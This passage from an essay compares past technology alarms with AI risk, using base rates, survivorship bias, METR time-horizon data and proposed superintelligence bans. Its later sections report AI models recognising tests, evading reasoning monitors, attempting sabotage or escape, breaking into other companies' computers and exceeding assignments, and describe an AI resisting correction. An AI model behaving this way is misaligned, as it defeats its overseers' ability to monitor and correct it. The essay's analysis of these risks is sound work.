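Sceptics of AI risk can reasonably object that these are the wrong comparisons. Many chemicals are poisonous, so it is no surprise that many warnings about chemicals are right. The fear about superintelligence is that it will end civilisation, and the natural comparison is with other predictions of that kind. The answer then looks quite different:

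| Reference class | How many were right |
| --- | --- |
| 88 alleged overreactions (Hansen and Tickner) | 28 real risks (32%) |
| 31 health warnings, 1948 to 1971 (Mazur) | 18 valid warnings (58%) |
| About 8 popular predictions that technology would end civilisation (Palladium) | 0 disasters (0%) |

The last row is the most relevant to the sceptics' argument but the least reliable, because it has so few cases and they overlap. It also counts disasters, while the other rows count real dangers, and a danger can be real without causing a disaster. Even Lewis, at CSIS, makes an exception for nuclear weapons. If he is right, at least one of the eight predictions concerned a real danger, and the count of zero disasters is a poor guide to whether a new prediction does too.

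It is hard to find a set of past alarms that is both large and relevant to AI. Most cases in a broad set have little in common with AI, and narrowing the set to more relevant cases may leave so few that changing the verdict on one alarm changes the whole result.

In 2023 a writer who was worried about AI proposed spending up to $20,000 on a dataset of past predictions that a new technology would cause a catastrophe. It would record, for example, whether the people building the technology believed in the danger, and whether the arguments could have survived scrutiny at the time. No such dataset seems to exist as of October 2026. The research group AI Impacts has a page of warning signs from the history of other technologies, but it lists examples and doesn't count alarms and their outcomes. A useful dataset would need a rule for including cases that doesn't depend on how they ended, and a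 record of what people did in response to each alarm.

### Arguing from examples

Without such a dataset, people mostly argue from examples, and it is easy to find examples for either side.

A sceptic could start with polywater. In the 1960s Soviet chemists reported that water condensed in very thin quartz tubes became thick and dense and froze only far below zero. In 1969 the American scientist Frank Donahoe warned in *Nature* that if this new form could grow by converting ordinary water, it might make the Earth as lifeless as Venus. He wanted researchers to treat it like a deadly virus until they knew it was safe. But polywater turned out to be ordinary water with impurities, so the substance Donahoe feared did not exist. Denis Rousseau of Bell Labs showed that its infrared spectrum looked much like that of his own sweat. There was also an early reason to doubt the danger, since plenty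 of water on Earth touches quartz and the oceans had not turned into polywater.

The alarm over overpopulation is a better example for the sceptic, because far more people believed it. The biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted in *The Population Bomb* (1968) that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s. New crop varieties helped to feed the growing population and may have averted famines, but his forecast was still wrong, because he had said that the famines would come even if governments started crash programmes at once. Fear of overpopulation also did damage by encouraging the Indian government to sterilise millions of people in the mid-1970s, many of them under pressure.

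Scientists still disagree about nuclear winter, so it doesn't belong on the list of false alarms, though sceptics often add it. Palladium claims that experts have no widely accepted case that nuclear weapons would destroy civilisation, and that activist scientists invented the nuclear winter models to frighten world leaders. Their motives are a reason to check the models carefully, but other scientists have since built new ones. In 2022 Lili Xia and colleagues estimated that famine after a war between the United States and Russia could kill more than 5 billion people. Researchers at Los Alamos, who modelled a smaller war between India and Pakistan, found that much less soot would reach the upper atmosphere than others had calculated.

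Some alarms have been correct, including those over asbestos and leaded petrol. Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, reported in 1898 that asbestos dust was harming workers. Britain did not ban all asbestos until 1999, and the World Health Organization estimates that past exposure at work kills more than 200,000 people a year. Five workers at a New Jersey refinery died of lead poisoning in 1924, and the next year the doctor Alice Hamilton and others warned that leaded petrol would endanger the public. Companies kept selling it for cars until 2021, when Algeria became the last country to stop using it.

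With CFCs, people acted much sooner. Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned in 1974 that the gases would destroy ozone, and in 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Governments agreed to limit CFCs two years later, and the layer is now slowly recovering. Some of the predicted damage happened before precautions prevented the rest.

People's favorite example is the atomic bomb, because a famous expert had dismissed the idea. In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the time, said that anyone who hoped to get power from splitting atoms was talking "moonshine". Leo Szilard read about the speech in a newspaper and, by his own account, soon thought of the chain reaction, in which each split nucleus releases particles that split more nuclei. He kept his patent on the idea secret, asked other physicists not to publish, and in 1939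 helped write the letter from Albert Einstein that warned President Roosevelt about a possible German bomb. Six years later, atomic bombs killed well over 100,000 people in Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

Szilard was right that an atomic bomb was possible, but the alarm about Germany was mostly wrong, since German scientists never came close to building one. The alarm also helped persuade the United States to build its own, so the case is hard to use as a simple argument for listening to warnings.

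Hand-picked examples, such as the clippings in Pessimists Archive, can't show how often alarms are false. Some writers on AI risk say that a sceptic would have to show that needless panic is more common than well-founded warnings, and that almost nobody tries. They are right, but the same objection applies to the story about Rutherford. His mistake shows that an expert can call something impossible just before somebody works out how to do it, but not how often that happens. Experts have also been right to reject many things, such as perpetual motion machines.

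People also misremember what the alarm was about. One of the old complaints about coffee, now a favourite example of a silly fear, was that coffee houses helped people plot against the government. Charles II of England tried to close them for that reason in 1675. In July 1789 Camille Desmoulins called a Paris crowd to arms outside a café, two days before the fall of the Bastille. Coffee houses didn't cause the French Revolution by themselves, but a king had some reason to worry about them.

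### Y2K

Averted harm is especially easy to mistake for a false alarm when the precautions succeed before a fixed deadline and most people never see them. This happened with at least part of the Y2K problem. The fault in two-digit dates was real and appeared well before 2000. In 1992, a 104-year-old woman in Minnesota was invited to join a kindergarten class because her birth year, 1888, was recorded as "88".

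Companies and governments spent several hundred billion dollars finding and fixing Year 2000 computer faults. American and Russian officers kept watch together in Colorado over the new year to prevent a computer error from starting a nuclear war. Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000, and many people concluded that the alarm had been unfounded.

We can judge the Y2K alarm by more than how quiet the night was. Programmers had set the clocks on test computers forward and watched some programs fail, so they knew what the unrepaired software would do. A few faults also remained after the repairs. A hospital computer in Sheffield miscalculated the ages of pregnant women for several months, and more than 150 of them received wrong results about the risk of Down's syndrome.

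The best evidence of overreaction comes from places that prepared less. Italy started late and spent relatively little, yet had few serious problems. Like the small firms that did nothing, it may have benefited from repairs by its software suppliers. The economist John Quiggin argued afterwards that many organisations could have waited to see what broke and then fixed it. His argument is good when applied to small systems, where a day of confusion does little harm, but less convincing for banks or power stations, where many faults at once could have been expensive or dangerous.

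Whether the Y2K alarm was false depends on the prediction. Unrepaired payment and record systems would have made serious mistakes, as predicted, but repairs prevented this. The prediction that planes would fall from the sky was probably a false alarm, though the repairs make this hard to prove. Listing Y2K as a single failed prediction obscures this distinction and the evidence that the precautions were useful.

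### What twenty failures would tell us

Suppose someone did compile a good list and found, say, 20 alarms about civilisation-ending technology, none of which had led to disaster. We still couldn't conclude that the chance of disaster next time is zero, just as a new driver who has made 20 trips without a crash can't conclude that crashes never happen.

A simple correction is Laplace's rule, named after the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. It adds one to the number of disasters and two to the number of cases:

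(0 + 1) ÷ (20 + 2) = 1/22 ≈ 4.5%.

The rule follows if we consider every possible rate of disaster, from 0 to 100%, equally likely before looking at the cases. Another common starting assumption, which gives more weight to very low and very high rates, would make the answer 2.4%. With so few cases, the assumption matters a lot. (Laplace's 1 in 22 happens to equal 4 in 88, but the two figures have nothing to do with each other. Hansen and Tickner's figure is a share of alleged false alarms that really were false, while this one is the chance that the next alarm ends in disaster.)

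We can also calculate an empirical bound, like the ones for the colliders. If each alarm has a probability *p* of ending in disaster, the chance of getting through all 20 is (1 − *p*)²⁰. Setting this equal to 5% gives

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 14%.

If the disaster rate were above 14%, a run of 20 alarms without a disaster would have less than a 5% chance. This bound assumes that the 20 alarms are independent. If they were only eight separate alarms with variations, Laplace's rule would estimate the rate at 10%, and the upper limit would be 31%.

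The next step is to include the evidence about the new case, using the same method as for the fire alarm in the office. A 5% starting probability is the same as odds of 1 to 19. If the evidence is five times as likely when the danger is real as when it isn't, the odds become 5 to 19, or about 21%. The table shows how this changes with other numbers:

| Starting probability | Evidence favours safety by 5 | Evidence favours danger by 5 | Evidence favours danger by 50 |
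| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 1% | 21% | 72% |
| 14% | 3% | 45% | 89% |
| 31% | 8% | 69% | 96% |

A good record of false alarms therefore helps the sceptic, but not as much as a convincing physical argument would. Two people who start from the same 5% can still end up at 1% and 72% because they interpret the new evidence differently.

The hard part is deciding how strong the evidence is. Experts' worry about a new technology is weak evidence of danger, however impressive it sounds, if experts were also worried in many of the alarms that proved false. For example, if experts gave warnings in 80% of the cases where the danger was real and 40% of the cases where it wasn't, their warning only doubles the odds that the danger is real.

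Averted harms change the calculation too. If three of the 20 dangers were real but people prevented the disaster, Laplace's rule gives an 18% chance (4/22) that the next danger is real and a 4.5% chance (1/22) that it ends in disaster.

### The alarms nobody could record

A list of predictions of human extinction would also suffer from survivorship bias. If one of the predictions had come true, nobody would be alive to compile the list, so every prediction on it must have failed, whether the danger was large or small.

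Suppose 1,000 planets have civilisations like ours, and each civilisation develops five technologies that critics say will kill everyone. If each technology has a 20% chance of doing so, the chance of surviving all five is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so roughly 330 civilisations would survive. Their historians would all record five alarms and no extinctions, just as they would if the technologies had been perfectly safe.

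Some philosophers think that survival is still evidence of safety, because people were three times as likely to survive if the technologies were harmless. Others reply that the survivors could not have observed anything but their own survival. Both sides can agree that the count of failed predictions is weaker evidence than it seems.

Parts of the record are still useful, because this bias is strong only for disasters that leave few or no people to write about them. If a technology had killed a tenth of humanity, we would know. A sceptic can fairly point out that many extinction scenarios should have less extreme versions, some of which we would expect to see if the danger were high. That argument doesn't work for all-or-nothing disasters such as a runaway strangelet, for which physical reasons to expect safety are more useful than a count of how often people have survived.

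In 2005 the physicist Max Tegmark and the philosopher Nick Bostrom found a way to avoid this bias when studying disasters that nature could cause by itself, such as the decay of empty space that people feared from colliders. They asked when the Earth formed compared with similar planets. They could not use the Earth's survival as evidence, because observers always find themselves on a planet that still exists.

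If such disasters were common, almost all observers would live on planets that formed early, before a disaster had time to strike. With one disaster hitting each part of the universe every 100 million years on average, the chance of surviving an extra billion years would be e⁻¹⁰, or about 1 in 22,000. Inhabited planets a billion years older than ours would then outnumber those the same age as ours by about 22,000 to 1, if equal numbers of planets formed at both times. But the Earth formed about 9 billion years after the Big Bang, and by the estimate Tegmark and Bostrom used, most similar planets are older. We would be very unlikely to find ourselves on a planet that formed so late if disasters were that frequent. Tegmark and Bostrom concluded, with 99.9% confidence, that these disasters happen less than about once in a billion years.

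The method works because even survivors could have found themselves on a planet that formed early. It also helps limit the estimated risk from colliders, since cosmic rays cause similar collisions throughout the universe. But it can't limit the estimated risk from a molecular assembler or a superintelligence because, unlike these collisions, neither has been occurring naturally for billions of years.

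## Where AI resembles the earlier cases and where it differs

A count of past alarms gives only a rough starting probability, and a better estimate depends heavily on which of those alarms the AI alarm resembles. The table compares AI with four of the earlier cases.

| | Grey goo | Burning atmosphere | Colliders | Recombinant DNA | AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Does the technology exist? | No | Yes, since 1945 | Yes | Yes | AI does, superintelligence does not |
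| Is it improving measurably? | No | Bombs grew quickly until the 1960s | Yes, in planned steps | Yes | Yes, quickly |
| Does settled theory rule the harm out? | No | Yes | Almost certainly | For ordinary experiments | No |
| Has nature already run the experiment? | No | Partly, in stars | Yes, with cosmic rays | Yes, genes move between species | No |
| Do the builders themselves warn? | Yes, though they had built nothing | They asked, then found it safe | Mostly they reassured people | Yes, and they paused | Some do, but they keep building |
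| Can small failures teach before a large one? | Probably | No | No | Yes | Yes, up to a point |

### What exists and what companies want to build

AI is already widespread. One Useful Thing's *30 Months on the Exponential (in Charts)* counts 180 models that are better than GPT-4 was at its release in 2023, and 19 of them run on a modern smartphone. But none of them is a superintelligence, so a sceptic can still compare superintelligence to the molecular assembler, which also exists only on paper.

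The comparison is fair up to a point, but the incentives are very different. Drexler and Phoenix argued that a factory fixed to a desk would provide all the benefits of assemblers, so nobody had a reason to build a replicator that could survive in the wild. AI companies do have a reason to build the kind of system people fear, because one that could do months of research without supervision would be worth a great deal of money. OpenAI says it is making strong progress towards an AI researcher by March 2028, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. The same abilities that would make such a system valuable would also make it hard to stop if it were pursuing the wrong goal.

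### How fast AI is improving

The best-known measure of progress comes from METR, the nonprofit that investigated the attack on Hugging Face. METR estimates how long skilled people need for a set of tasks, mostly in software, and gives the same tasks to AI models. It then fits a curve of roughly this form to each model's results:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)ᵇ)

Here t is the time a person needs to complete the task, and b controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50%, so h is the model's time horizon. METR (2026) put GPT-4's time horizon at 3.5 minutes. The middle rows of the table come from Lee (2026), *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*.

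| Model | Released | Time horizon at 50% success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | at least 16 hours |

From 3.5 minutes to 16 hours is about eight doublings in three years, or one every four and a half months.

The last two values are very uncertain. When people got excited about the figure for Opus 4.6, METR's David Rein wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." METR considers anything above 16 hours unreliable, because its collection contained few tasks that the newest models could not do. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR's data file in October 2026 put Mythos Preview at 17.4 hours, with a plausible range from 8.5 to 55.

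A 50% success rate is also a low standard. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus complains that a graph at 50% success leaves out reliability, which he considers the main problem with generative AI. At 80% success, the horizon for Mythos Preview falls to 3.1 hours. He notes that there are no data for 95% or 99%. If the curve above kept its shape, the horizon would be about 27 minutes at 95% and three and a half minutes at 99%, though a few faulty tasks could easily distort that end of it.

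Other critics object to the tasks. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, calls them contrived because a computer can score all of them, the model never has to work with anyone else, and mistakes rarely have serious consequences. He also thinks METR timed too few people and chose them from too narrow a group.

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed the results of 26 models on 228 tasks and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This makes the progress between GPT-4 and o1 look less impressive, but not the progress since then, which took place in the range where longer tasks are harder.

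In November 2026, METR published a new version, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, with much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still growing exponentially, but the models do worse when a task requires judgment. METR asked them to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

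A different kind of test shows even faster progress. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small interactive puzzles that come without instructions, so a model has to work out the rules by trying things. People can solve all of them. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, the best AI model scored 0.5%. By September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the foundation's standard set-up, which is the fair comparison. (The same model scored 99.9% with memory-management features that OpenAI had designed, so that number tells us less about progress.)

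### From tests to real work

Estimates of how much work AI can do by itself range from nine minutes to 17 weeks. One Useful Thing attributes the high figure to "other studies" without naming them. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam derives the low figure from data that Google and OpenAI published about AI agents doing real tasks for the companies' own researchers. He found that the agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Extrapolating from METR's chart gives figures 41 and 33 times as long.

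Some of this gap was predictable, because METR timed generally skilled programmers, and someone who knows a company's code may finish the same job up to ten times faster. Naam thinks the rest comes from the messiness of real work, and that the gap is growing. He is probably right that nobody should read a 16-hour horizon as two days of an engineer's work.

But the same company data show rapid improvement. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents completed 23% of two-to-four-hour research tasks in March and 46% in October. The rate for four-to-eight-hour tasks rose from 13% to 35%. Success rates vary widely by type of work, at 79% for monitoring a training run but only 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. As *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) notes, OpenAI cautions that its staff may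 have changed which tasks they hand over, so better models may not explain the whole rise.

### AI that speeds up AI research

Progress could speed up further if AI takes over the work of improving AI. Anthropic said in September that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervise that work, and the figure is open to some doubt because Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings.

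On 5 November, METR published an outside check based on an 11-week investigation inside Anthropic between August and October. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. On Anthropic's own index of test scores, progress since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as in the earlier period (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR's best guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, or about 0.7 of the 0.9 increase.

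METR acknowledged weaknesses in the evidence. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR thought the true speed-up might be anywhere from 1.3 to 3. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, and progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the recent acceleration. Anthropic's employees estimated that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR treated this as very weak evidence. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of METR's assessment.

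There is also reason to doubt how much AI contributed. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. METR was confident that computing power for training had not grown faster than before, but computing power is only one input.

An earlier METR experiment also gave modest results. METR had six models work on a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, with up to $10,000 to spend on each run. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that the best two achieved speed-ups of about 1% and 1.5%, and that human contributors spend roughly $2,500 for each 1%. These models were weaker than the unreleased ones at Anthropic.

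### No equation and no cosmic rays

Physicists could calculate whether burning nitrogen would spread and how strong gravity would be in a collider. Nobody can calculate from the billions of numbers inside an AI model what it will do in a situation its makers have not tested, and today's models may have little in common with a superintelligence anyway.

This is a problem for both sides. Yudkowsky's claim that a superintelligence would by default wipe out humanity is an argument about goals and incentives, and nobody can check it the way they would check an energy balance. The lack of a proof that AI is safe doesn't make disaster likely, but it does mean we can't extend to AI the confidence we now have in the colliders, which came mostly from physics and had little to do with earlier alarms being false.

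Cosmic rays are a natural version of a collider's experiments, but there is no natural superintelligence to observe. The closest example is probably humans, who became much better at planning than other animals and unintentionally drove many species to extinction. People who worry about AI cite this example, but it is a single case, and evolution shaped humans to compete for food and territory, while companies train AI to be useful to customers. The example shows that a more intelligent species can be dangerous to others, but we can't use it to estimate how likely a machine is to be dangerous.

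### Warnings from the builders

Most of the physicists who built the colliders told the public not to worry. The AI industry is unusual because some of its leaders say publicly that their own work may be moving too fast. The open letter *Pacing the Frontier* raised the question of speed in July 2026. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote that AI had begun to improve itself "across the industry". He wanted outside evaluators inside the laboratories, agreement between companies on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) describes the aim as giving safety measures time to catch up.

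OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, according to The Indian Express, while Nvidia's head, Jensen Huang, and President Trump disagreed with it. The industry is therefore divided, although Nvidia sells chips to AI developers and would lose money if they slowed down.

Sceptics suspect the motives of people who warn about AI. Writing for CSIS, Lewis argues that companies have learned to use frightening stories to get attention. A warning also makes a product sound powerful, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei published his warning. A rule that slows everyone down might suit a company that is already ahead.

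One way to judge a warning is by what the people issuing it give up. Berg and his colleagues put off their own experiments, and so did everyone else in the field. Anthropic's rate of progress had roughly doubled by the time its chief executive asked for a slower pace, and METR found no sign of it slowing down. The company could answer that stopping alone would only let less careful rivals take the lead. That may well be true, but a warning from someone who carries on is weaker evidence of danger than one from someone who stops. OpenAI's decisions to pause training and shelve a model after the incidents with AI agents are stronger evidence, because the company gave something up.

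Builders can also draw wrong conclusions from good information. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, wrote about METR's findings: "AI is speeding up our research, but it’s hard to say exactly how much." He is well placed to know how fast the models are improving, but he has no special insight into how a superintelligence would behave, because he hasn't seen one either.

### Learning from small failures

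A collider that could make a deadly strangelet would give no warning, because the first one would convert the whole Earth into strange matter. AI is much more like recombinant DNA, where small failures can come first. AI systems fail in small ways all the time, and companies can study the failures and change the next model, as they did after their agents broke into other companies' computers. Learning from small failures is one of the better reasons for optimism, and it helps explain why dangerous technologies such as jet engines became safe.

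Learning from small failures works only if they resemble the large one and people have time to react. There is some reason to doubt both conditions. According to OpenAI's safety report, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, showed more signs than its predecessor of recognising when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. If a model behaves well mainly because it recognises the test, good results are weak evidence of how it would behave elsewhere. The check has weakened but not yet failed, since OpenAI's monitors could still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape when they had access to both the reasoning and the actions.

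The same model was the first that OpenAI had released to the public after rating it "High" for AI self-improvement. In recursive self-improvement (RSI), each AI system helps to build a better one. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that if every new model arrives sooner than the last, people have less time to check that one is safe before it is helping to build the next. Sceptics such as City AM's writer assumed that new technologies spread slowly enough for society to get them under control. That was true of the railways, but it is harder to assume of AI, which may be developing twice as fast as a year ago.

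It also matters who gets to learn from the failures. In an article for The Conversation, two scholars of innovation credit nanotechnology's good record partly to the wide range of people who helped manage its risks, including activists and other non-experts. They complain that AI policy relies much more on technical experts and the heads of AI companies. Anthropic's redactions are a good example. McCandlish defended them by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and would help other companies go faster. That is a reasonable concern, but the redactions leave the public unable to check a finding about its own safety.

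### The sceptics' best reply

A sceptic can accept all these measurements and still think that superintelligence is not coming, because nanotechnology also succeeded without bringing the molecular assembler much closer. *How Nanotechnology Survived The Failure of Its Metaphor* lists some of the field's results: quantum dots that give televisions better colours, the tiny fat particles that carry mRNA vaccines into cells, and modern computer chips. These came from chemistry and materials science, not from little machines that place atoms. A plot of the field's patents and sales in 2010 would have shown impressive growth, but that growth was not evidence that grey goo was any more likely.

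AI might go the same way. Perhaps today's models will become extremely good at programming, mathematics and anything else a computer can mark, while general intelligence requires something quite different. LeCun thinks so, and said in September 2026 that large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude, are "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. METR's results on judgment fit his view. So do the interviews at OpenAI, whose researchers said that the core ideas behind its latest models still came mostly from people. (One of them doubted that this advantage would last for any length of time.)

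This seems to me the strongest argument the sceptics have, but the analogy holds only if the measured progress in AI has little to do with superintelligence. Sales of quantum dots had no connection with self-copying machines, whereas the ability to finish increasingly long tasks without help is plainly part of what a superintelligence would need. Scores rose even on ARC-AGI-3, which was meant to test how models cope with unfamiliar problems. The essay on nanotechnology also points out that AI lacks a clear split between the vision and the product. Companies could sell televisions without building nanobots, but a chatbot that seems to think is both the vision and the product people pay for.

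The sceptic's other good point is that trends stop. A forum post from early 2026, *METR Time Horizons*, calculated that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024, and predicted a return to the slower pace in 2026 or 2027. The reason is that companies had been rapidly increasing the share of their computing power spent on reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets rewarded for success. A share of 1% can quickly grow tenfold, but a share of 50% can at most double, and after that, spending on this training can grow only as fast as the whole budget. METR's November update didn't show the slowdown yet, at least on tasks that a computer can mark.

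Faster research might make up for the lost growth, but it doesn't have to lead to an explosion. Suppose that an improvement of one unit helps AI to produce r further units, which then produce r² more, and so on. If r is below 1, the total is

1 + r + r² + r³ + … = 1 ÷ (1 − r).

With r at 0.5, the original improvement doubles and then the process stops. It keeps going by itself only if r reaches 1. Cunningham and colleagues concluded in September 2026 that the feedback loops in AI research were not yet self-sustaining. METR's later finding of a doubled pace is consistent with this, since a loop can be useful long before it can run on its own. METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind about this several times and had little confidence in the conclusion. Mowshowitz sees much more significance in the same report. In *AI R&D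 Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, he writes that a naive extrapolation puts full self-improvement less than a year away.

### What the forecasters expect

Many experts expect a much longer wait. In June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys specialists and "superforecasters" (people with a good record of prediction), published new forecasts of when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive. The median expert said 2050, and the median superforecaster said 2047. The survey used a demanding definition of AGI, which was AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every occupation that isn't mainly physical. Such an AI would still fall short of superintelligence in some ways, but most people would find it alarming.

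The dates also assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert thought 80% likely. Taken together, the two figures imply that the chance of AGI by 2050 is roughly

0.8 × 0.5 = 40%.

This number is approximate because the medians may come from different people, but it is still surprisingly high for what counts as the slow forecast.

The institute has also said that recent test results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. Others have underestimated it as well. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra predicted that the best time horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. In early March she called that forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), because the best time horizon had already risen from about five hours to about 12. Mowshowitz reports that METR's team had not expected to find a large acceleration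 at Anthropic.

Other forecasts have overestimated AI's progress. In 2025 the scenario AI 2027 predicted that AI would by now complete software tasks that take people months. Naam calculates that this is more than 100 times longer than the tasks AI can handle in real work inside the companies. Forecasters have tended to underestimate how well AI would do on tests, and some have greatly overestimated what the results would mean in practice. We can't tell from either pattern when superintelligence will arrive, but together they are a good reason to keep the range of dates wide.

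### Rising capability and catastrophe

Progress in a technology is not by itself evidence that it will destroy the world. Between 1945 and 1961 the largest nuclear bombs became about 2,500 times more powerful, but this brought the atmosphere no closer to catching fire. The colliders also went to higher energies without bringing the feared disasters closer. In both cases the feared mechanism did not work at any of the energies reached.

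It therefore helps to split the alarm about AI into two claims. One is that capability will keep rising until somebody builds a superintelligence. The other is that this would lead to catastrophe. The overall risk is

chance of catastrophe = chance that superintelligence arrives × chance of catastrophe if it does.

The numbers below are only illustrations:

| Chance of catastrophe if it arrives | Overall risk if arrival is 20% likely | Overall risk if arrival is 80% likely |
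| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 0.2% | 0.8% |
| 10% | 2% | 8% |
| 50% | 10% | 40% |

The measurements of progress are a reason to move from the middle column towards the right-hand one. They are good evidence against the claim that superintelligence will never arrive, and they make grey goo a poor comparison, because nobody ever measured assemblers improving every few months. But they are much weaker evidence about which row we are in, so two people can agree completely about METR's data and still disagree fiftyfold about the danger.

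Progress does have some bearing on the second claim. A more capable system can do more damage when it goes wrong, and GPT-6 Astra exceeded its assignment more often than an older model did. But better AI can also help people find faults in other AI, and companies may take the problem more seriously as it grows. OpenAI's documented research effort on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September, and grew faster after the attack on Hugging Face. It is unclear whether such work will keep up with the models.

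Evidence about the mechanism would settle the second claim. To cause the disaster that Yudkowsky describes, an AI would have to pursue a goal that its makers did not intend and be able to stop them from correcting it. Small examples of unintended goals already exist, but so far people have been able to shut the systems down once they noticed the problem. We can't use METR's charts to predict how long that will last, because they measure how well AI completes the tasks people give it, not whether people could stop it.

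## Whether the record makes a ban on superintelligence premature

People who want to ban superintelligence want to do it before anyone knows how dangerous it would be. Their opponents call this premature. The history of false alarms supports that objection only if a mistaken ban would also do a lot of harm.

### What the proposals would prohibit

The best-known proposal, the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence at least until scientists broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and there is "strong public buy-in". It came out on 22 October 2025, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025).

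The Statement calls for a conditional ban, which would last until two conditions are met. Its supporters disagree about how strict it is. The AI researcher Stuart Russell said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", just a demand for adequate safety measures. Another signatory, writing in Asia Times, called it an unequivocal call for a global ban. Either could be right, because the conditions don't specify who would decide that scientists agree, or how much public support is enough.

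The Statement has more than 70,000 signatures. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, the retired admiral Mike Mullen, Steve Bannon and Prince Harry among the signatories. Another is Frank Wilczek, who helped write the review that found RHIC safe. He evidently doesn't think that a false alarm about one technology discredits a warning about another, though he is no more an expert on AI than most of the other signatories.

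The institute also published a poll in which 64% of Americans said nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, claimed that 95% "don't want a race to superintelligence". He seems to have overstated the result, since the poll found that 5% supported the current lack of regulation, and people can want regulation without opposing a race.

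In September 2026, US Senator Bernie Sanders announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a bill he wrote with Representative Greg Casar to ban superintelligence permanently. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes him as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban. The bill would also pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules, and some violations could lead to 20 years in prison. Several employees of leading AI companies endorsed it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

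The bill has not moved since it went to a Senate committee in September. On 2 December Sanders called AI a national emergency in a Senate speech, but this declaration has no legal effect. *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Sanders plans to bring the bill back in January, when Democrats will control both chambers of Congress. President Trump could still veto it.

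AI companies want something weaker than a ban. On 30 November, Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed safety thresholds, government power to block unsafe models, and possibly a 60-to-90-day wait before a powerful new model could help develop its successor. He still considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", as Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports.

### Distant, impossible or merely unproven

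Daniel Castro, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, argues in *Sanders-Casar AI Ban Would Sacrifice American Innovation* (2026) that a ban would sacrifice medical and economic progress "based largely on predictions about what AI might become". He calls many of the worst risks speculative. Townhall's *Bernie Sanders Is Set to Declare AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026) similarly argues that uncertainty is a reason for caution but "isn't evidence of catastrophe". It argues for delaying a ban long enough to find out what AI can do.

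Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* goes further and calls superintelligence a fallacy. It argues that intelligence is a subjective judgment, like beauty, and that runaway self-improvement is impossible because nearly all real processes eventually level off. The second argument is weak because self-improvement could level off far above human ability, just as aircraft speeds levelled off far above those of birds.

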